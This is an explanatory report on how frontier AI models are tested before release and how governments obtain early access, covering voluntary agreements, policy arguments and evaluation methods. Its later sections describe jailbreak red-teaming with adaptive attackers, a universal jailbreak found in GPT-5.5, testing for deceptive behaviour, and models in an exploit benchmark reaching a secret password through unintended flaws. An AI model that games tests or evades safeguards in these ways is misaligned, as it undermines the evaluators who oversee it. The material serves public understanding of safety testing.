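# Testing AI models before release and giving governments early access

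## What pre-release testing and early government access are

Pre-release testing, which specialists call pre-deployment evaluation, examines what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work before the company offers it to outside users. The safeguards are measures to stop users from getting harmful help: training the model to refuse, classifiers (smaller programs that screen questions and answers), monitoring, and account controls. Early government access lets a public agency run its own tests on the model before release.

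Leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test their most capable models and publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model. Much of the testing focuses on a few serious dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks. In the United States and the United Kingdom, government access depends mainly on voluntary agreements. People disagree about what these agreements are worth, partly because "release", "testing" and "access" can each mean several things.

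### From training to general release

A new model can pass through four stages: training, internal use, limited release and general release. In training, the company runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers can test partly trained copies. During internal use, the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write code, before any customer has it. A limited release gives access to customers or partners the company has approved. In a general release, anyone can sign up to use the model, or download its weights if the company publishes them. Some models skip the limited release. Starting with a small approved group and opening access more widely later is usually called staged release.

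Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to a limited group of organisations. It let the launch partners of a programme called Project Glasswing use the model for defensive security work, then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software so they could scan and secure their systems.

"Pre-deployment" usually means before a limited or general release. A model that a company's whole engineering staff uses every day still counts as undeployed in this sense, although some of the dangers exist before release. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model that acts against its instructions can do so on the company's own network. Companies do plan some earlier testing. Many have a safety framework, a written policy that defines dangerous capability levels (thresholds) and the protections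 required at each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists a timetable for evaluations among the features these policies share, with testing during training and after deployment as well as just before it.

There is less evidence that governments test models at the internal stage. In May 2026 the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced that its AI testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that "remain unreleased". NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not specify whether those models were still inside the companies or had already been shared with selected partners.

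### Who does the testing

The company has the weights, the tools and the knowledge of how its engineers trained the model. It also wants to sell the model. Its testers include red teams, who deliberately attack the model to find where it fails.

External evaluators are organisations outside both the company and government, such as METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. What they can learn about a model depends heavily on the access the company gives them. Anthropic runs its internal evaluations on its own infrastructure, while outside testers use an API, the kind of connection customers' software uses to send requests and receive answers. For eligible tests, Anthropic turns off storage of those requests and answers.

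Government bodies have no product to sell, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private tester may lack. They may also get a version of the model with reduced safeguards. According to NIST, developers frequently give its centre versions in which they have weakened or removed the refusals and filters. Testers can then measure what the model can do separately from how well it refuses.

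The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new name and the centre's tasks: make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The tasks do not include approving or refusing releases. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing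 agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists nearly the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most documents about the centre's testing use the name CAISI.

Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave its purpose as building public expertise by "carefully examining, evaluating, and testing new types of AI". In February 2024 the institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing. A year later Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced that "Safety" in its name would become "Security". In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected its work on risks such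 as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a new team on criminal misuse. The institute's website currently places it in the science department, while the government's central site places it in the Cabinet Office.

UK AISI is not a regulator. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, reported that the institute intended its evaluations to give early warning of harm, not to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". The institute would publish selected results but keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests.

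### The promises, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden administration that their own staff and outside experts would red-team major new models before release, and that they would publish reports on the results. They did not promise governments access to the models. White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the companies will engage closely with governments "as appropriate", but in a passage about sharing information. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* noted that this was the first time all seven had committed to outside testing before release. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

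The model-specific commitments in the July text applied only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. On that wording, a company trailing its rivals could release its best model yet without being required to test it. The September 2023 version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the threshold to the most advanced model made by the same company. The companies intended both versions to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described the July commitments as a first step towards binding obligations.

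The Bletchley Park summit followed in November 2023. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union, meeting with executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, recognised the importance of working together on testing the next generation of models. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in ensuring that models are externally evaluated before and after deployment. The UK government (2023) presented this as a move away from letting companies alone decide whether their models were safe. But the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, contains no commitment by any company to provide a model to any government. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for pre-deployment testing, and that, according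 to Politico, three of them had not done so by late April 2024. If there was such an agreement, the published statement does not include its terms, so it is hard to establish what each party had agreed to do.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025. The text often mentions governments but not access. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held by an online archive of AI policy documents, uses "as appropriate" four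 times, three of them to qualify the role of a company's home government in evaluations, in setting thresholds, and in receiving information too sensitive to publish. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", governments take part in their risk assessments, so a company could comply without involving governments in those assessments.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not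 legally binding.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI that likewise let the government evaluate models before they are publicly available. By then CAISI had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk identified these as the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary process through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The order contains no promise by any company. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August as the deadline for designing the process. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*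 rules out reading the relevant section as authority for mandatory licensing.

The 2026 order's access period runs for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", so the government gets access before a limited release. The 2024 memoranda, as NIST described them, refer to public release. If a company gave a model to fifty chosen customers in March, to the government in May and to everyone in June, it would fit the 2024 description but not the timing in the 2026 order.

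Another voluntary pact came in September 2026, when Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". Two months later, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Four tests of a commitment

All of these texts are voluntary, but they are not equally empty or equally strong. Four questions help to tell them apart.

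1. Is the commitment specific about models, versions and timing?
2. Can outsiders see whether the company kept it?
3. Does an adverse finding have a consequence?
4. Does breaking the commitment cost the company anything?

The first question includes the word "versions" because companies keep changing a model until the day it ships, and sometimes afterwards. A tester who examined an early copy may have learned little about the one customers get. The third and fourth questions are also separate, because a company might hand over every model, be told that one of them is dangerous, and release it anyway without breaking its word.

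The Seoul commitments contain both a precise promise and a vague one. The precise promise is to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France. It does fairly well on the first question because it names a document and a deadline, though each company has some room to argue about which of its models count as "frontier". It does very well on the second because anyone can check whether the document was published on time. It fails on the third because publishing a policy produces no finding about a model. On the fourth, the text contains no penalty, so a company that missed the deadline would have risked only embarrassment.

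The vague promise is to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". The text leaves the company to decide which models to assess, at what point in training, and what is appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, a January 2025 paper on this phrase, suggests what a specific version might involve. It lists items such as the location and ownership of the computing clusters, the security steps taken, and which internal groups and outside bodies will run the evaluations, with what resources and for how long. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept this Seoul promise, because an assessment halfway through training may leave no public trace, and the companies' general promise of transparency has an exception for sensitive commercial information.

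On the third question, however, the vague promise does better than the precise one. The companies also promised to continue developing a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below their thresholds, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy it at all. That is a serious consequence on paper, but the company both sets the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it. Again, there is no stated penalty for breaking the promise.

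The evolving state of the science, which the Seoul signatories cited, is a good reason to word the commitments loosely enough that companies can update their tests. A fixed list written in May 2024 would have aged badly, and the signatories undertook to explain publicly any change of approach. But the changing science is a much weaker reason to let the company alone decide when testing during training is appropriate.

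## The main views on whether voluntary access is enough

Most of the published argument about these agreements falls into four views, and several people hold more than one of them. Companies and critics do not form two opposing sides. Two of the companies that let CAISI test their models have asked Congress for a law, and some of the strongest opponents of requiring government approval before release have worked in the White House or run companies that build AI models.

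### Cooperation gets more than compulsion would

Government testers want a company to provide a version of its model with reduced safeguards and engineers who can explain odd results. Some tests have to run on classified systems. The case for voluntary access is that a willing company will cooperate quickly and well, while a company under orders will do the minimum.

CAISI's leadership has argued for the benefits of voluntary access. When the centre announced its newest agreements in May 2026, its director, Chris Fall, said they would help it "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment". NIST credited the agreements with encouraging voluntary product improvements and described their terms as flexible enough to keep up with the technology. The terms do seem flexible, since CAISI renegotiated its two older agreements in less than two years without a vote in Congress. Officials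 from other agencies can join the tests and comment through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

Microsoft argued in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments", because government bodies hold knowledge that no company has. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* attributes the statement to Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Besides giving governments access to its models, Microsoft plans to work with NIST on shared datasets and procedures for attacking AI systems, and will study with UK AISI how well safeguards work. An inspector who saw only finished models might never get that kind of help.

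The Trump administration also argues that compulsion would do harm. After the June 2026 executive order, the White House said that it was not overseeing AI models, because that "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted in Daily, Halse and colleagues, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's "AI czar", stressed the same day that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the partisan conservative site NewsBusters. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also supports voluntary testing and wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to lead it in partnership with the companies.

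Anthropic's promises of 30 June 2026 show how much a company can offer without a statute. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company committed to giving government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards, having its technical staff work alongside the evaluators, and setting aside computing power for government tests. But Anthropic made this offer on the day the government lifted export controls on two of its models, so it is poor evidence of what a company gives when it is not under pressure.

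The argument also has a gap. Fall and Microsoft describe the benefits of cooperation, but neither claims that a legal duty would destroy them. Aircraft makers cooperate closely with inspectors whom the law obliges them to admit. The conclusion that compulsion is worse rests on the assumption that a company under a duty would send a worse copy of the model, or fewer engineers and more lawyers. That could well happen, but it is a guess. Supporters of this view also assume that companies will stay helpful when a test result threatens a launch date. And they have to concede that if terms are easy to change, a company could ask for narrower ones next time.

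### Access needs a law behind it

In spring 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the journalist Shakeel Hashim described a case in which voluntary access had gone fairly well in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer). UK AISI had tested the model's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI said it had fixed. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Hashim praised the companies for letting testers in and did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. He objected that the testers could not establish whether the model was safe to release, and that the company had no obligation to listen to them. He thought no developer, OpenAI and Anthropic included, "should be the one who gets to decide".

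Hashim's two complaints need different remedies. A better agreement could, without any law, give testers enough time with the final version to check a fix. Making a company listen is harder, because someone outside the company would need the power to stop or delay a release.

Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published on 10 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the proposal as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information they need, and that detailed rules drafted in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers, which is why Anthropic supported transparency laws first. He changed his mind because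 the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had made one of the predicted dangers real. He now wants the government to treat the most capable models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

The accompanying proposal from Anthropic (2026) would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic used in training) and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At least one independent evaluator would examine the company's models and unredacted risk reports, then publish a review. A government agency could act in four situations:

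- The company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

The remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could require restrictions on a model already in use. The third situation is close to the one Hashim complained about. The agency would have a reason to act if an evaluator never got a fair chance to examine the final safeguards, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

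Anthropic offers this power to block as one of several options, with limits that lawmakers could attach. One would require the agency to ask a court to impose the remedy. Another would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. That second limit protects companies from an official with a grudge, but it would also leave the agency without a case if classified tests alarmed the government while a private evaluator hired by the company saw no great danger. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggests rating the evaluators and assigning the best ones at random. It also says that, ideally, a government agency could do the evaluating itself, which would close the gap but bring back some of the discretion that the limit removes.

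OpenAI wants a legal duty with much weaker enforcement than Anthropic proposes. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI would recommend changes but "not … approve or block deployments". The company would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's line-by-line commentary on the proposal, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, identifies the lack of power to block releases as the sharp difference from Anthropic's proposal.

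Three months later, OpenAI's language was more urgent. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned, and he wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. But he referred readers to the June blueprint for the details, so he was not calling for a government veto.

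OpenAI's plan would therefore address only part of Hashim's complaint. CAISI would be entitled to test models, and adverse findings would become public. That might embarrass a company into delaying a release, but the company would still make the decision. Some politicians want more than the June order but have not settled who should decide on releases. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he would make reporting and monitoring mandatory, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, complained that the voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

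Everyone who holds this view assumes that evaluators can tell an unacceptable model from an acceptable one reliably enough to base a law on the result. Both companies admit that the institutions are not ready. Anthropic writes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist, and OpenAI would delay the duty until CAISI can carry it out. A law passed now would either have to take effect later, once there are competent testers, or give legal weight to tests that people are still learning to run.

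### A government gate would do damage of its own

Opponents of requiring government approval before release call the idea an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, floated a licensing scheme along those lines and met resistance from the industry and from other parts of the White House.

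Sacks has made the best-known argument about delay. In the week after Trump signed the June order, Sacks said on television that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted, as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports. In May he had joined Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop AI models, in a late push against a draft order. According to Fortune (2026), that draft allowed for voluntary government testing up to 90 days before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured it. Tech Policy Press reports that even after officials had rewritten the draft to forbid mandatory licensing, Sacks worried that the reviews might one day become mandatory. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* identifies the same possibility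 in the final order but welcomes it, because a workable mandatory system would need the government's new benchmark for dangerous abilities.

By Sacks's own numbers, a 90-day wait would use up between a third and a half of a lead of six to nine months. A 30-day wait, the maximum in the June order, would use up between a ninth and a sixth. A fixed wait also shortens the lead only once, because each release arrives a month late but the company can use the model internally and work on the next one in the meantime. So the delay argument is strong against a slow or open-ended review and fairly weak against a short one with a deadline. Opponents of review can reply that short reviews get longer. They could even quote Amodei, who complains in the same essay that a medicine typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and who wants the FDA to move faster.

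Officials' incentives are a more serious problem. Officials get blamed if they approve a product that hurts people, but hardly anyone notices the benefits of a product they refused. Marchand, in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, applies this to medical AI. He fears that cautious officials would withhold systems that could save patients, on a hunch that the systems might later give harmful information. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that government chokepoints expand unless somebody checks them, and invite political capture. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued similarly on 17 July that a body with the power to decide when a model is safe enough will probably end up serving the companies it regulates or the politicians above it.

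That argument is partly about motives, because the companies asking for rules are among the market leaders. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Sacks on a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". When OpenAI asked California in August to add to its AI safety law, an expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be part of the company's intention, implying that it had other motives too. Anthropic's thresholds partly address this concern, since they would bind Anthropic and exempt a small start-up. But a start-up would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival to the leaders.

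Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have the most to fear from badly designed conditions for release. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, close accounts and fix its filters after release. A developer that publishes its weights cannot do any of this for copies that other people run, and users can train those copies to stop refusing requests. If monitoring were a condition for release, a closed model might qualify when an equally capable open model could not.

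*Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article in AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng's newsletter *The Batch*, questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, because regulatory capture could leave only a few models getting through. If governments do intervene, the article calls for a predictable process that is "reasonably permissive". It discloses that Ng sits on the board of Amazon, a company involved in the dispute it describes. Lehane, who wants mandatory rules, also insists that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

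A gate might also drive customers towards models it does not cover. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks people have exaggerated the risks of AI, though by less and less. He reports that open-source developers saw the government's intervention against Anthropic as a win, because they expect businesses to want models that officials cannot take away. But the most capable open models come from Chinese companies, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in July, and a business that adopts one risks damage to its reputation and a future American ban. If a gate pushed customers towards these models, more of them would be using models that no American tester had seen before release.

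Opponents of giving the government power to block a release have yet to explain who should decide. Without that power, the decision stays with a company that earns money by releasing. Open weights make this problem worse because nobody can recall them after a mistake. The critics' best points concern discretion, secrecy and delay, and a law could limit all three with published standards, deadlines and appeals to a court. Their case against any power to block releases depends on a prediction that politicians would gradually weaken those limits.

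### "Voluntary" already misdescribes the system

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer until the dispute was settled. Fortune's newsletter *Eye on AI* concluded in a headline, reprinted in MEXC's *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026), that the United States now had a licensing regime and "just doesn't want to admit it". The Cato Institute also thought the government might have created an FDA for AI in practice, and that this unofficial version could be worse than an official one because nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

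On this view, the wording of the agreements matters less than what officials can do to a company that displeases them. They can use export controls, and in February 2026 the Pentagon used another tool when it labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to supply a model without its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute was not about pre-release testing, but any company negotiating with the government would remember it. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) said on 10 July that, with the Fable episode still recent, AI companies "need to keep the government happy". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* predicted that government involvement would be the norm for future releases.

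The administration rejects this description. It says that the order's provisions are voluntary, and the White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. *The Batch*, however, describes the early, limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as "government-mandated". Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense if officials made their wishes plain without formally requiring OpenAI to follow them, which is the kind of informal pressure the critics object to.

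Some critics of the directive would accept a formal government power instead. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the restrictions, repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the directive did not meet that standard. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* also accepts that states have a right to regulate their companies, but asks for a more transparent process. The foreign policy institute Chatham House was more worried about the effect abroad. Its article *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), dated 2 July, called the American approach volatile and argued that it was undercutting global safety and governance.

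This describes the pressure on companies convincingly. It is less clear that the pressure makes the access agreements any stronger, because a threat enforces an agreement only if it depends on whether the company keeps that agreement. Anthropic had not refused to let anyone test Fable 5, and says it spent the weeks before launch working with the US government and UK AISI to attack the model's safeguards. The restrictions followed a report by researchers at Amazon. A company could therefore honour its agreement in full and still lose its product, and a company that broke its agreement would not know whether to expect any penalty.

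The term "licensing regime" may also imply more process than there was. A licensing authority has a standard, an application and a decision, but Anthropic complained that it got a letter with no specific reasons. People who hold this view are also generalising from a few dramatic months, and officials might never use export controls this way again. The view leaves open what should come next. Anthropic treats the episode as a reason to pass a statute, while the Cato Institute treats it as a warning about government vetting of any kind.

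### The facts on which the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how far to trust companies or officials with a dangerous technology. But much of it depends on seven questions that evidence could help answer.

1. How much do company reports reveal? Anthropic proposes that an outsider reading a company's risk report should reach roughly the same conclusion about the danger as someone with all the company's information. If system cards already come close to that, there is less need for a law. If they leave out the results that matter, outsiders cannot judge the company's decision at all.

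2. What does access allow? "Access" could mean a month with a reduced-safeguard version and an engineer on call, or a few days with an early copy. The case for cooperation depends on testers usually getting something like the former.

3. Do testers find faults, and do companies fix them? NIST claims that its agreements lead to product improvements. Hashim's objection is that testers may be unable to check the repair.

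4. Do promises hold when they become costly? A company loses little by sharing a model that it expects to pass. The useful cases are those in which keeping the promise would have meant a delay, a lost customer or an embarrassing publication.

5. What follows an adverse finding? The company might change the model, postpone the release, publish an explanation or do nothing. The government might respond too, and the Fable restrictions raise the further question of whether it responds to its own testers or to somebody else's report.

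6. Are the testers independent? They depend on companies for access and on politicians for their budgets and jobs. A law would not cure either problem, and by raising the stakes of each test it could make both worse.

7. What would a law change? Supporters expect it to secure access and attach consequences to the results. Opponents expect delay and favouritism, and defenders of the present system fear that companies would stop volunteering anything beyond the legal minimum.

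## How companies test a model before release

Before releasing a model, a company chooses which version to test, measures whether that version has dangerous abilities, and compares the results with its thresholds. It also tests the safeguards by attacking them and checks how the model behaves when working on its own. Outside testers usually join at some point, and someone in the company then decides whether to release the model. These steps overlap. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI was still tightening its internal controls on GPT-6 Astra in response to early test results on the model's hacking abilities, and it released the model in September.

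### Choosing the version

During training, engineers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints or snapshots, and the company chooses which to test. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risk, had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April. If OpenAI changed the model in the two weeks between, SecureBio's scores would not reflect those changes.

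Testers also have to decide how many of the safeguards to leave on. To test a model's abilities, they want a version with reduced safeguards, and SecureBio's checkpoints had the biology filter switched off. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) explains that the company offers one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards on biology and hacking, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved users. Anthropic ran its tests for catastrophic risks on Mythos 5.1, without those extra safeguards, and applied the results to both. This is the more cautious approach because the extra safeguards could hide some of the model's abilities in testing and wouldn't give it new ones.

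Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or in a multi-agent mode, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports tests of the single agent unless it states otherwise. This choice is harder to defend. If several agents together can do more than one, which is presumably the point of the mode, the single-agent scores understate the capabilities available to customers.

A smaller model passes if it is weaker than a model that has already passed. Anthropic combines many tests into one capability index, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. Opus 5.5 had stayed below the company's higher thresholds, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 did too. For Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest new model, Anthropic skipped the biology tests that need human experts and participants and used only automated ones. This approach saves a lot of expensive work, but a single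 index can hide uneven abilities. On one part of one biology test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 beat both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It then struggled to design new sequences from its predictions, which Anthropic gave as one reason for treating it as less dangerous.

### Measuring dangerous abilities

Automated tests are the cheapest way to look for biological danger. A program gives the model questions or design problems and scores its answers. On SecureBio's tests of expert-level knowledge, the GPT-5.5 checkpoints outscored all the human experts. On longer, multi-step tasks, SecureBio found the results strong but less conclusive. The difference matters because a model can answer questions about a virus correctly without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

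Companies also use expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and grade how useful it is. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, reports that more than a dozen experts gave Claude Mythos Preview a median grade of 2 out of 4. That grade meant the model was a "force multiplier" that saved experts meaningful time but did not consistently produce new ideas.

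An uplift trial measures the help directly by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the uplift is the gap between the groups' grades. As of July 2025, the institute, an advocacy group that compares AI companies' safety practices, had found no such trial in the reports of six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

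Groups that small can detect only a large effect. With nine people in each, the two averages would have to differ by about one standard deviation (the typical spread between individual participants) to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The Mythos Preview results suggest how noisy such trials can be. In a trial in which people wrote virology protocols, those using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average and nobody produced a complete protocol. The average was 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 and probably not worse at biology, so the difference between those two may be noise.

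To test a model's hacking ability, testers give it software to break into. ExploitGym, a public benchmark, starts from a known flaw. The model has to turn a crash into the ability to run its own code on the target, then read a secret password stored outside the area it is allowed to work in. Models sometimes get the password through a different flaw, so an AI judge checks whether they used the intended one. In Anthropic's published results for Mythos 5.1, each model judged its own attempts. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built the benchmark with collaborators including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

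Companies test whether a model could do AI research well enough to replace their own engineers or make them much faster. The worry is that faster AI development could give models the next dangerous ability before anyone has prepared for it.

All of these scores depend on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability with tools, prompts and repeated attempts. A high score is fairly solid evidence of ability, because a model is unlikely to complete a task like breaking into a server by chance. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave up too soon, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. Testers therefore need to describe their elicitation in more detail when they use a low score to argue that a model is safe than when they use a high score to argue that it is dangerous.

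### Comparing the results with thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. To set these levels, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's AI safety law (SB 53) and other regulations.

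A model passes if it stays below the threshold, but scores alone seldom settle whether it does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. It confirmed the finding on 3 September in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

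OpenAI released the model anyway, and its policy allowed it to. Crossing the threshold obliged the company to add protections, even for use by its own staff. It encrypted the checkpoints, isolated the systems more strictly, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job. It also planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. So a threshold of this kind decides how a company releases a model more than whether it does, and a great deal then rests on the protections. (Some companies have held releases back after tests, which is a matter for a later section.)

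### Attacking the safeguards

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks in two ways. In the simpler test, other AI models wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to trick GPT models into helping with biological, violent or cyber harm. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to spot familiar tricks. In the harder test, an attacker read each answer and changed its approach over several turns. Astra succeeded only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

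That standard is hard to meet when n is large. If each attempt has an independent chance p of getting through, the chance that the model withstands all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, the model withstands ten attempts about 90% of the time, but a hundred attempts only about 37% of the time. Real attackers would probably do better, because they learn from their failures. However, OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product, which an attacker would also have to get past.

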